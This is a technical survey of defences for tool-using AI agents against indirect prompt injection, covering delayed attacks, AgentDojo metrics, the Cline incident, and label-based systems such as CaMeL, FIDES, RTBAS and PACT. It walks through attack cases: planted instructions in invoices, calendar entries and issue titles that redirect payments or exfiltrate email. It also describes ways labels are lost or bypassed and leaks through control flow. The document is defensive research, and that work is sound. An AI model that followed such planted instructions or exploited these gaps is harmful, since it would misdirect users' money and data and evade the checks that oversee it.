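# Defending tool-using AI agents against prompt injection over many steps: monitoring, provenance tracking and what they cost

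## How an injected instruction reaches a later tool call

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that calls tools such as an email client, a web browser or a banking interface, reads what they return, and repeats this until it has finished a task. Agents now send emails, make payments and change code for their users, and much of the text they read while doing so comes from outsiders. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions into the model's input so that the model works toward the attacker's goal. In the indirect form, the attacker puts the instructions in an email, a web page or a file that the agent reads during its ordinary work, rather than sending them to the model directly.

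Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack against Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and code-completion engines, and described possible outcomes including data theft, fraud and injections that spread by email from one user to the next. They attributed the weakness to retrieval, because taking in outside text blurs the line between data and instructions. Processing a retrieved page then comes close to running untrusted code.

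### The agent loop

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break the loop into six steps. Slightly condensed, it runs like this:

1. The model receives the operator's system prompt and the user's request.
2. In some agents, the software adds passages from a document database.
3. The model may write out some reasoning. It then generates a tool call, which consists of a tool name and arguments such as a recipient and an amount.
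4. The runtime, the ordinary program around the model, executes the call.
5. The runtime appends the tool's output to everything that came before, and the loop goes back to step 2.

The accumulated text is called the context, and it is all the model sees when it chooses its next action. A run is the full sequence of steps on one task. Some tool calls only fetch information. Others, such as payments, emails and deletions, change something outside the agent or send data out. A defence has to guard these consequential actions.

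Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVISO*, write the loop down compactly. If $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action it takes, then

$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far and $\pi$ is the model, treated as a probability distribution over next actions. The next action depends on the whole of $h_t$, whoever wrote its parts. A sentence that arrived in $o_2$ is still part of $h_9$ and can still affect $a_9$. This is all that a delayed attack needs.

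A conventional program can keep its inputs apart, but agent software puts them in one context and marks the boundaries with separators. Wang and colleagues point out that the model processes the whole context as a single sequence, and that the separators do not isolate one trust level from another. The US standards institute NIST, in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, describes this as the latest form of an old security problem, in which a system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that detectors, special training and data markers are all attempts to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. It recommends treating the model as a "confusable deputy", meaning a system that an outsider can trick into using its legitimate powers.

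Better models are still vulnerable to prompt injection. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers more than 250,000 attack attempts by over 400 participants on 13 frontier models. Attackers succeeded at least once against every model. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, so the choice of model matters, but anyone deploying an agent still has to assume that an injection will sometimes work.

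### One invoice, two runs

In an example from Yan and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B. The invoice gives the amount, but it also contains an instruction to transfer the payment to account C. The agent cannot discard the invoice, because the amount appears nowhere else. Yan and colleagues propose that the user or the operator must authorise the operation and its target, while other details may come from outside. The agent may therefore take the amount from the invoice, but not the recipient.

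Suppose first that the agent opens the invoice, the line about account C enters the context, and the model's next action is the harmful call, a transfer to C.

Now suppose that the agent is more thorough and makes two checks before it pays:

| Step | Agent's call | New text in that step, seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the invoice | An amount and some payment details |
| 2 | Look up the supplier in the contacts | A name and a postal address |
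| 3 | Check the balance | Enough money |
| 4 | Transfer the amount to account C | An ordinary payment of the right size |

The harmful call comes three steps after the agent read the invoice. A filter that recognises the planted line on arrival stops both the immediate and the delayed run. But the filter can easily miss the line, because invoices normally contain payment details and this one may look like a notice of a new bank account. In the immediate run, a check that compares the proposed call with the latest tool output may still catch the attack, because that output contains the planted line. In the delayed run, the latest output is a bank balance, and neither the balance nor the transfer looks wrong. The evidence is a mismatch among three messages: the request names B, but the invoice names C and the call uses C. A filter that judges one message at a time cannot detect this mismatch.

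Making such a filter stricter means interrupting more harmless tasks. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a trained classifier that inspects tool outputs. Across three models, it intervened in 61% to 65% of the tasks that contained no attack, and on average 10% to 18% of attacks still succeeded. Zhang and colleagues were comparing the classifier with their own defence, so one might discount these figures somewhat, but the classifier would still perform poorly.

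They also traced a delayed attack through a simulated office environment. The user wanted a lunch event added to the calendar. The description of an existing event contained instructions to read the user's unread email, forward it to an outsider and delete the sent message. After reading the calendar, the agent looked up a contact and created the lunch event, as the task required. It proposed to open the unread email only at the third decision.

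If the user in the invoice example had written only "pay this invoice", the invoice would be the sole source of the account number, and an attacker could simply put a false number in the usual place without injecting any instruction. Supplying a false but plausible value in this way is called parameter poisoning. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of malicious data separately from indirect prompt injection. The distinction matters because a defence that looks for instructions will not detect a false value.

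### What the attacker controls

Zhang and colleagues set out the threat model that most work on these defences assumes in some form. The attacker can write to places the agent may later read, by sending an email, publishing a web page, editing a shared document or calendar entry, or inserting a database record. The attacker cannot interfere with the user's request, the system prompt, the tool definitions, the runtime or the company that serves the model. The defender trusts the runtime and the operator's policies, and treats all outside content as untrusted, even when a legitimate tool returned it. An attack succeeds only when the runtime carries out an unauthorised action, so in the invoice example, a proposed transfer to C that the runtime withholds does not count as a success.

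Papers differ on which inputs an attacker can control under this model. Wang and colleagues call document databases partially trusted, but note that most work treats them as trusted. Zhang and colleagues exclude malicious tool definitions, whereas Kim and colleagues assume that an outside attacker can hide instructions in a tool's name or description. Someone who plans to install third-party tools should therefore check whether a defence was tested against malicious tool definitions.

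An incident in February 2026 shows that an injection can cause damage far from where it enters. The maintainers of Cline, a coding tool, used an AI agent to sort incoming reports on GitHub. Adnan Khan (2026) reported in *Clinejection* that from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could hijack this agent through the text of a report. The attacker could then tamper with a shared build cache, reach the separate workflows that publish Cline's releases, and steal their credentials.

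Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used a compromised publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. The one addition was a script that installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on the user's machine. Cline had released a corrected version by 11:23. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays an account from the grith.ai blog, puts the downloads at about 4,000 and traces the token's compromise to an instruction in the title of a GitHub issue. In that account, the AI agent that sorted issues read the title, and the harm appeared in a different workflow. A monitor attached to the sorting agent would have had to catch the misuse during that agent's run.

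### Three kinds of defence

Labels mark each piece of data with its trust level, and anything the agent derives from that data gets the same label. A fixed rule can then block a payment whose recipient came from the invoice. Replay starts from a saved state and generates the agent's next action again, for instance without the invoice's suspicious line, to check whether the model still proposes the same transfer. A monitor adds up warning signs over the run's many steps, so several weak signs can together raise an alarm.

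### Four rates

Comparing such defences takes four numbers. An invented test shows how they relate. A tester has ten user tasks and two attacker goals, and pairs each task with each goal to get 20 attacked cases. The defended agent produces these results:

| Outcome | Attacked cases |
|---|---|
| User's task completed, attacker's goal not | 13 |
| Both completed | 1 |
| Attacker's goal completed, user's task not | 2 |
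| Neither completed | 4 |

The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, here 3 of 20, or 15%. Utility under attack is the share in which the agent completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's goal, here 13 of 20, or 65%. In the other four cases (20%), the agent did neither the user's task nor the attacker's, perhaps because the defence stopped the run.

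The tester also runs the ten tasks without an attack. The agent completes eight, so benign utility is 80%. The defence intervenes in two, so the false positive rate is 20%. In one, it removes a line the agent did not need, and the agent still finishes. In the other, it blocks a legitimate payment, so the task fails. The other failure is the model's own mistake, so benign utility would stay below 100% even if the defence had no false positives.

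Published figures sometimes use different definitions. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines utility under attack as above and sometimes reports its complement, 35% here, as the "untargeted" attack success rate. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on an AI model, counts every user task completed when an injection is present, whether or not the attacker's goal was also achieved. Under that definition, the invented results give 14 of 20, or 70%.

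A defence can have a low attack success rate and still prevent the agent from doing most of its ordinary work. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, no attack on the model Qwen3-Max succeeded when a defence restricted the agent to a preselected list of tools, but the agent completed only 6% of the tasks that contained no attack.

### AgentDojo

Most of the measurements in this field come from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four working environments, each with its own tools and its own stored emails, files, messages or accounts. Every environment has a suite of user tasks and a set of attacker goals, and the benchmark pairs every task with every goal in the same suite. The original release had 629 attack cases. Zhang and colleagues used a later one, in which the Workspace suite grew from 6 attacker goals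 to 14 and the total rose to 949:

| Suite | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attack cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, cloud drive) | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages, files) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, restaurants, car hire) | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (transactions, statements) | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 35 | 949 |

At least part of the growth came from NIST, whose version of the benchmark, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, added mass data theft goals that the original has since adopted. Workspace now supplies 59% of the attack cases, so an overall attack success rate mostly reflects office work. The 97 user tasks, run without an attack, measure benign utility and false positives, so each task changes either figure by about one percentage point.

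One Banking task asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, much as in the invoice example. The tester's attack text goes in marked places in the stored data that an outsider could realistically have written. The benchmark's tasks take up to 18 tool calls. After each run, fixed code checks the state of the environment, for example whether money has moved, to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent could hijack the judge too.

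AgentDojo offers limited evidence about delayed attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that most of its injections take effect right after the agent reads them, and a smaller group one or two turns later. Every attack also happens within a single run, as *Bad Memory* (2026) points out in its study of injections that an agent stores and reads again in a later session. Two papers that both report 949 cases may describe quite different tests, because AgentDojo leaves the attack text to the tester. Zhang and colleagues used three fixed families of attack, while for *Muse Glimmer 30B* a language model rewrote each attack until it worked, up to six times.

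## Labelling data by origin and enforcing rules on the labels

In the delayed version of the invoice attack, several ordinary steps separate the planted line from the transfer to account C, so a filter that judges one message at a time does not detect the attack. With labelling, the runtime marks the invoice as coming from outside, copies that label to everything the agent derives from the invoice, and checks the label when the agent tries to pay. The runtime does not have to recognise the planted line as an instruction.

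Security researchers call this information-flow control, and the idea is decades older than language models. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an account of the company's efforts to build it into agent software, describes three steps:

1. The runtime labels each piece of data as it enters. The user's request gets the label "trusted" and the invoice gets "untrusted".
2. The runtime propagates the labels. Whatever a tool or a model produces gets a label computed from the labels of what went in.
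3. Before each tool call, a policy engine compares the labels with a rule for that tool. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

The policy engine is ordinary code and does not use the model to make its decisions. Whoever writes the invoice controls its text but not its label. A hijacked model can therefore propose the transfer to C, but the check will block it.

### Two levels of trust

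The simplest scheme has two integrity labels, $\mathbf{T}$ for trusted and $\mathbf{U}$ for untrusted. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, order them as $\mathbf{T} \sqsubseteq \mathbf{U}$, which means that trusted data may flow to places meant for untrusted data, but not the other way round. When a step combines inputs with labels $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$, its output gets their join:

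$$\ell_{\text{out}} = \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n$$

With two levels, trusted ($\mathbf{T}$) and untrusted ($\mathbf{U}$), the join of several labels is $\mathbf{U}$ if any of them is $\mathbf{U}$, and $\mathbf{T}$ otherwise. Derived data takes the join of its inputs' labels, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted, even if its content looks sensible. The strictest rule for a consequential action allows the call only if the choice of tool and every argument are labelled $\mathbf{T}$.

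The logic comes from a model of computer integrity that Kenneth Biba published in 1977. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies two of its rules to agents. A program that reads data below its own integrity level drops to the level of that data, and a program may not write to anything above its level. A trusted agent therefore becomes untrusted when it opens the invoice, and can then no longer authorise a payment. Both rules are necessary, because the first lowers the agent's level and the second makes that level limit what the agent can do. A stricter version of Biba's model forbids reading lower-integrity data, which would be useless for an agent whose job is to read strangers' email. The agent can regain authority only through endorsement, in which a trusted party, usually the user, approves the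 particular action.

Secrecy labels work in much the same way. A label can list the people allowed to read a document, and data derived from two documents is readable only by people on both lists. In an example from Microsoft, Alex's agent reads an email from Priya with early sales figures and another from Marco. Only Alex can read a reply based on both ({Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}), so the agent cannot send it to Marco without asking. The same rule also limits the damage in an attack, because even a hijacked agent cannot send data to someone outside the list.

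### One invoice taints the whole run

Here is the longer invoice run with integrity labels. The context label is the join of everything in the context so far.

| Step | New text | Trust in its source | Context label afterwards | May the agent pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user's request to pay account B | T | T | Yes |
| 1 | The invoice | U | U | No |
| 2 | The supplier's contact entry | T | U | No |
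| 3 | The account balance | T | U | No |

At step 4 the agent proposes to transfer the money to C, and the runtime blocks the call. The number of steps since the agent read the invoice makes no difference, because nothing in steps 2 and 3 can raise the label again. Costa and colleagues' scheme labels even the contact entry and the balance as untrusted, because the model had already read the invoice when it chose to look them up.

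The runtime also blocks the transfer to B, because both transfers come from the same untrusted context and the labels do not distinguish them. As a result, the agent cannot pay anyone after it reads the invoice.

A careful runtime over-labels a model's output because the model processes its whole context as one sequence, so the runtime has to assume that every part influenced the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes more precise label propagation through language models as an open problem. One suggestion in the paper is to replace the hard labels with a graded estimate of how much each source contributed.

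Costa and colleagues added labels and checks to an ordinary agent loop running on GPT-4o and tested it on AgentDojo. The defence stopped every attack, but few people would want to use the resulting agent for banking. With no attack present, the share of Banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20%. Completion did not fall in Travel, because many of the tools there may run in an untrusted context as long as nothing confidential leaks.

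### Splitting the model in two

One way to avoid this is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern in 2023. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes it as a privileged model that has access to the tools but never sees untrusted data, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted data but has no tools. In the invoice example, the quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the amount. Even if the planted line fools the quarantined model, that model cannot make a payment.

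The quarantined model's answer is still untrusted, because otherwise an attacker could get text treated as trusted by having a model paraphrase it. *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that persist across several requests, gives the answer the combined labels of all its inputs. The privileged model can then pass the answer on without reading it.

*Language-Based Agent Control* argues that the ban on tools is stricter than necessary. Its system lets a subordinate model call tools and uses the labels to restrict those calls once the model has read something untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that CaMeL and FIDES, the best-known systems of this type, stay closer to Willison's design.

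### CaMeL writes the program before reading anything

CaMeL (2025), whose first author also led the work on AgentDojo, settles the plan before any untrusted text arrives. A privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. For the request to pay the invoice to account B, the program might look like this:

```
invoice = open_file("invoice")
amount  = extract(invoice, "amount due")
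transfer(recipient="B", amount=amount)
```

A custom interpreter then runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. At `extract`, the interpreter passes the invoice to a quarantined model and tags the answer as coming from the invoice. At `transfer`, it checks the tags on the two arguments against the policy for payments. The recipient came from the user and the amount came from the invoice, which a policy can allow, so the legitimate payment goes through. The line about account C has no effect because no part of the program reads an account number from the invoice.

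The design gives two guarantees as long as the tags are correct. Untrusted text cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read that text. No value reaches a tool argument unless the policy accepts its origin and its readers. Neither guarantee covers a value's content, so an attacker who edits the invoice can still change the amount. CaMeL also doesn't try to stop attacks that only alter text, such as a poisoned document that produces a misleading summary. If the user writes only "pay this invoice", the recipient has to come from the invoice, so CaMeL falls back on asking the user.

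Narisetty and colleagues repeat the results of the original CaMeL paper. With the model o3, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. Although their company builds its own tools on this kind of enforcement, Narisetty and colleagues point out that CaMeL and related systems were tested mostly on fixed sets of attacks, and that several filters that had done well on fixed sets did far worse once attackers adapted to them.

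### FIDES hides untrusted data in variables

A program written in advance cannot take account of what the agent discovers on the way. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop and lets the planner, the model that chooses the next action, decide one step at a time:

1. When a tool returns a result, the runtime labels each field in it.
2. If a field's label is more restrictive than the current context label, the runtime stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The context label stays as it was.
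3. The planner can use the variable's name as an argument in a later call. It can also ask a quarantined model a question about the contents, and the answer goes into a new variable with its own label.
4. If the planner really has to see the contents, it can open the variable. The context then takes on the variable's label.
5. Just before a call, the runtime replaces the names with the stored values and checks the labels against the policy.

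In the invoice run, the planner's context contains the request, the supplier's name and the balance, with a variable in place of the invoice body. The planner has the quarantined model extract the amount, then proposes a transfer of that amount to B. The choice of tool and recipient is labelled $\mathbf{T}$, and only the amount is labelled $\mathbf{U}$. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted amount. The ordinary labelled agent could not use such a policy, because everything it proposed had the same label.

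Costa and colleagues add a way to handle tasks whose next step must depend on what the agent reads. The planner can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, or to choosing from a short list. The label records this restriction, and a policy may accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would refuse untrusted prose, because a single bit cannot carry an injected instruction. The version of FIDES that they ran on AgentDojo did not include this feature, so the results below do not measure how well it works.

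Their formal guarantee is explicit secrecy. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two states of the stored data that are identical in everything public and may differ in what is secret, written $d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2$. Let $g$ be the combined effect on that data of the tool calls the agent actually made. Then

$$d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_{\mathbf{L}} g(d_2).$$

Replaying exactly the same calls on different secrets does not change anything an outsider can see. The proof treats the model as a deterministic function and ignores clues such as timing. It also does not establish whether a different secret would have led the agent to make different calls.

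For the attack tests, Costa and colleagues used injected text that names the tools the agent should call, again with GPT-4o:

| Agent | Successful injections, checks off | Successful injections, checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 152 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

The column with the checks off shows that hiding data is not enough on its own. The planner sometimes opened a variable, read the injection and followed it. At that point, only the policy check can block the attack.

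These counts exclude cases that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks but Costa and colleagues reclassified by hand. Some exclusions are clearly right, such as calls that AgentDojo counted even though the runtime had blocked them. Others were actions that the policy allowed, such as Slack messages without links. A count of zero therefore means that no attack violated the policy, but attacks whose goals the policy allows may still have succeeded.

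The way the tests assigned labels also favoured FIDES. A field was labelled untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the defence had perfect labels for the attacks it was tested on. The policies also did not check whether tool arguments were trusted. Suppose the user writes only "pay this invoice". The planner could have the quarantined model extract the account number, then pass it to the transfer tool without seeing it. The decision to make a transfer would be trusted, so the money could go to an attacker. Costa and colleagues say that a stricter policy could require trusted arguments too, but that policy would also block payment of an honest invoice.

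*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that verified the publication status of the works it covers, lists CaMeL as peer reviewed and FIDES as a preprint.

### RTBAS asks which parts of the context matter

An agent often has untrusted text in its context that has nothing to do with its next action. It may have read a web page an hour before the user asks it to pay the rent. Here it would be enough to forget the page. Siddiqui and colleagues had earlier proposed searching for a smaller set of inputs that leads to a similar answer, but this can take 16 to 64 extra model calls when there are four to six label levels, according to Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*. Their own system replaces the search with a single estimate:

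1. Before the agent generates its next message, a screener marks the parts of the context that the next action is likely to depend on.
2. The runtime joins the labels of those parts.
3. It blanks out everything in the context with a more restrictive label than the join.
4. The agent proposes a tool call from what remains.
5. If the policy for that tool accepts the joined label, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the runtime asks the user.
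6. The tool's result gets the join of its own label and the label from step 2.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that lists the relevant parts of the context. The other measures how strongly a small open model attends to each part while processing a draft of the agent's output, and feeds these measurements to a classifier trained on 40 labelled test cases. The classifier was 81% accurate on held-out data.

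The screener is only 81% accurate, but step 3 makes its errors much less dangerous. If it wrongly treats the web page as irrelevant, the runtime blanks out the page, and the agent may fail for lack of information. If it wrongly treats the page as relevant, the user gets an unnecessary question. In either case, the agent does not act on untrusted text while the policy engine treats the context as trusted. The label used in the check is therefore guaranteed to cover everything the agent saw when it proposed the call, provided the original labels are right.

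RTBAS helps less in the invoice case. A good screener marks the invoice as relevant because it contains the amount, so the label becomes $\mathbf{U}$ and the runtime asks the user about the payment. With only two trust levels, any other untrusted text in the context also stays visible, because its label is no more restrictive than the invoice's. The user then has to decide whether to approve a payment that an injection may have influenced.

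Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS with GPT-4o on the original 629 AgentDojo cases, skipping disallowed calls instead of asking a simulated user. They report that it stopped every attack that violated the policy. One Workspace case got through, in which text wrongly labelled as the user's own contained a possible injection. Zhong and colleagues assigned labels by the type of data, which makes their test more realistic than one that assigns them by looking up where the attacks are.

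### Wrong labels at entry

Every guarantee above depends on labels that someone else supplied. Narisetty and colleagues think that none of the systems they surveyed specifies well enough how labels are assigned, and they expect real deployments to fail at this step. Systems usually trust everything in the user's message, including text pasted from elsewhere. If a user pastes in a supplier's email that contains an attacker's instructions and asks the agent to deal with it, those instructions get the system's highest trust label, and no later step will lower it.

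Missing labels are just as dangerous. RTBAS treats any unlabelled part of the context as public and trusted, and so does Microsoft's released version of FIDES, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). A developer using FIDES who forgets to label the email tool therefore switches off the integrity check for email without seeing an error. Microsoft is considering the opposite default, which would be safer but would cause more over-labelling. A forgotten label would then break a task rather than open a security hole, and a broken task is much easier to notice.

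Labels can also be too coarse or wrong. In one AgentDojo task, the agent should change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction's subject line but treated its amount and date as trusted, and the planner changed the password because the amount looked high. This broke no policy, as Costa and colleagues note, but the sender of a payment chooses its amount, so an outsider could trigger the password change by sending the user a large payment.

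Tools can also lose labels. Zhong and colleagues give the example of one tool that may send private messages and another that returns sent messages as public data. If an agent sends a secret to its own user and reads the message back, the secret is now labelled public. Untrusted text can come to be treated as trusted in the same way, and this can happen over longer periods if an agent stores text in memory without its label.

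Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so the address can be trusted even if the body cannot. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation, or code changes from an authenticated maintainer, could justify looser labels. For tools that come without labels, Microsoft proposes inferring them from the tool's description, so that anything fetched from the open internet is untrusted and anything behind a login is private. These rules reduce the number of labels people have to set by hand, but they cannot detect when an authenticated colleague has forwarded an attacker's text.

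### Influence that passes through a decision

Suppose the user writes, "Pay account B the usual 500 euros if the invoice says the work is finished." The recipient and the amount come from the user. The invoice supplies only a yes or a no, and no data from it is copied into the transfer. A system that tracks only copied data will therefore label the transfer as trusted, even though whoever wrote the invoice decided whether the money moved. Security researchers call this kind of influence an implicit flow.

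The standard reply is to label the decision too. *SPA* keeps an extra label, $pc$, for the current position in the program. A step that uses the values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ gets the label

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = pc \sqcup \lambda(x_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \lambda(x_n),$$

and inside a branch or loop that depends on a value $v$, $pc$ becomes $pc \sqcup \lambda(v)$. Every step under "if the invoice says the work is finished" is then untrusted, including a transfer whose arguments all came from the user. This closes the gap, at the price of some over-labelling inside the branch.

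Under FIDES, a policy can accept an untrusted answer that has been restricted to yes or no. This limits how much an attacker can express, but not how much harm the answer can cause. In the example, one bit is enough to release 500 euros. Such a policy seems reasonable when the answer chooses between harmless actions, but much less so when it decides whether a payment is made.

Secrets can leak through decisions in the same way. If an agent opens one of two public web pages depending on a secret, the owner of the pages learns one bit from the visit without receiving any secret text. With $k$ pages, each visit can reveal $\log_2 k$ bits, so a choice among 256 pages can reveal a byte. Explicit secrecy permits this because it compares outcomes only for a fixed sequence of calls. Costa and colleagues argue that noninterference, a stronger property that also covers such leaks, would be impractical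 because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has read something secret.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which defines a formal language for agent programs, argues that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, and that leaks through control can be efficient there. Agents fit this description because any text they read can change what they do next. The calculus tracks control as well as data, and the paper proves a form of noninterference for every agent written in it, but the proof does not show how many everyday tasks those agents could still finish. For most office agents, explicit secrecy already rules out the simplest theft, in which the agent pastes a secret into an outgoing message. Leaks through control are a greater concern for short, valuable secrets, such as passwords or keys, because an attacker can learn them from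 only a few of the agent's choices.

The CaMeL paper reports leaks of this sort in its own system. Narisetty and colleagues list two that worked. One passed information through an indirect dependency. In the other, the attacker triggered an exception (an error that interrupts the program), so whether later steps ran could reveal something about the data. The CaMeL paper also discusses a timing channel, which the implementation mitigates, and concludes that the system remains vulnerable to side channels. Handling these channels more fully would require a more complicated interpreter, but much of the case for these systems is that the enforcing code is small enough to verify.

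*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that checks the record of a finished run separately for copied content and for influence on the agent's decisions. This can help a team find gaps in its labelling, but it happens too late to stop a payment.

### Actions below the tool call

All these systems check labels when the agent calls a tool. This works well for a payment, which is a single call with named arguments, but less well for a coding agent whose main tool runs arbitrary commands. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ActPlane* that an agent can write a script at one step and run it at another. The policy engine then checks only the request to run the file, while the consequential action happens inside the script.

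ActPlane attaches labels to processes, files and network connections at the operating-system level and passes them on whenever one affects another. On a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built from the instruction files of 64 software projects, it resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many policy violations as the alternatives they tested, including FIDES. Many of these violations are lapses such as committing code without running the tests, so the result shows better coverage of hidden actions rather than better resistance to injection. ActPlane also tracks labels only within one machine, and an ordinary shared build cache, like the one in the Cline incident, doesn't carry them.

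### Labels in released software

By 2026, label-based enforcement had moved from papers into software that developers can install, most visibly at Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub. Microsoft announced on 20 May 2026 that FIDES ships with the core package of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft describes the feature as experimental and leaves it off by default.

Microsoft's example is an agent much like the one at Cline, which reads public GitHub issues and can read files, write files and post comments. An attacker posts an issue with instructions to read a file of passwords and post the contents. The runtime labels the issue untrusted. The agent can still read the password file, but the runtime marks the contents as private, so the call to post them fails because the comment tool accepts only public data. If the instructions had been to overwrite a file, the write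 call would have failed because the context was untrusted. By default, the framework also hides the issue from the main model behind a variable, as in the original FIDES. If a developer turns this off, one untrusted issue causes the rest of the run to be treated as untrusted, which Microsoft lists as a current limitation.

GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, can label its results if the client requests it. It marks content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. This rule is easy to apply, but a private repository can contain text copied from outside. With an experimental flag enabled, GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, can read these labels and keep a running context label. It enforces policies for selected tools from GitHub's own server and does not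 yet support third-party servers.

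## Tracing where each argument of a tool call came from

A running context label marks everything the agent proposes after opening the invoice as untrusted. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by changing how the agent works. CaMeL writes a program in advance, and FIDES hides untrusted text behind variables. Other defences let the agent read the invoice like any other text, and a separate component tries to work out which source supplied each argument of the proposed call.

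Tracing an argument of a tool call to its source is harder than following a value through an ordinary program, where the code shows every copy and calculation. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a colleague half the cost of a dinner, and the transaction record gives a total of 120 euros. The agent proposes a transfer of 60, a number that appears nowhere in the context because the model calculated it from the user's "half" and the record's 120. A label on the record shows that the context contained outside text, but it doesn't show which arguments that text affected, in this case the amount and not the recipient.

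### A separate rule for each argument

In the invoice example, the user names account B and the invoice supplies the amount. The legitimate call and the attack then look like this:

| Proposed call | Source of the recipient | Source of the amount | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to B | User's request | Invoice | Allow |
| Transfer to C | Invoice | Invoice | Block |

Both calls contain data from the invoice, so a monitor that checks only whether a call contains outside data must allow both or block both. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of this and builds a monitor called PACT around it. CaMeL and FIDES can both set a different condition for each argument, although the paper describes them as making one decision for the whole call. PACT adds a general vocabulary for these conditions and a way to apply them to an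 agent that revises its plan after every step.

Each tool gets a contract that assigns every argument one of six roles. A *target* says where something goes (a recipient, an account, a web address, a file path). A *command* is something to execute, a *credential* is a secret, and *content* is text such as the body of an email. A *selector* picks out an object, and a *control* argument changes how the tool behaves, for example whether it overwrites a file. The role determines how much trust the argument needs, on a scale of four levels:

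$$\text{TRUSTED} > \text{USER} > \text{TOOL\_OUTPUT} > \text{EXTERNAL}$$

A target must come from the user or something more trusted, while content may come from outside.

Every value $v$ carries a set of sources $\mathcal{O}(v)$ and a trust level $\tau(v)$. (It also carries a list of outstanding checks, left out here.) When the agent combines two values, the result keeps all the sources and takes the lower trust level:

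$$\operatorname{merge}(\langle O_1, \tau_1 \rangle, \langle O_2, \tau_2 \rangle) = \langle O_1 \cup O_2,\ \min(\tau_1, \tau_2) \rangle$$

Just before a call, PACT compares each argument $v_i$ with the minimum trust $\tau_i^{\min}$ and the forbidden sources $F_i$ in its contract. The call goes ahead only if every argument satisfies

$$\tau(v_i) \geq \tau_i^{\min} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{O}(v_i) \cap F_i = \emptyset.$$

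Account C came from the invoice, so it is EXTERNAL and fails the test for a target, while account B passes. The published list of typical roles doesn't include amounts, so whoever writes the payment tool's contract has to decide what an invoice may determine.

The set of sources, $\mathcal{O}(v)$, matters in long runs. A tool that reformats text from a web page may return it with the higher level TOOL_OUTPUT, but the web page stays in the set, so a contract can still forbid that source. When Fan and colleagues stopped accumulating sources across steps in a controlled test, security fell from 100% to 80%.

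### Finding the source of a value

All this presupposes that somebody knows the tags. In a real deployment PACT has to infer them, in this order:

1. If the value exactly matches something in the user's request or a trusted constant, it gets that source's tag.
2. If it exactly matches a field in an earlier tool output, it gets the tag of that field.
3. If it is a recognisable transformation of known values, it gets their merged tag.
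4. If the source is still unclear and the argument has a sensitive role, such as a target, PACT assigns low trust.
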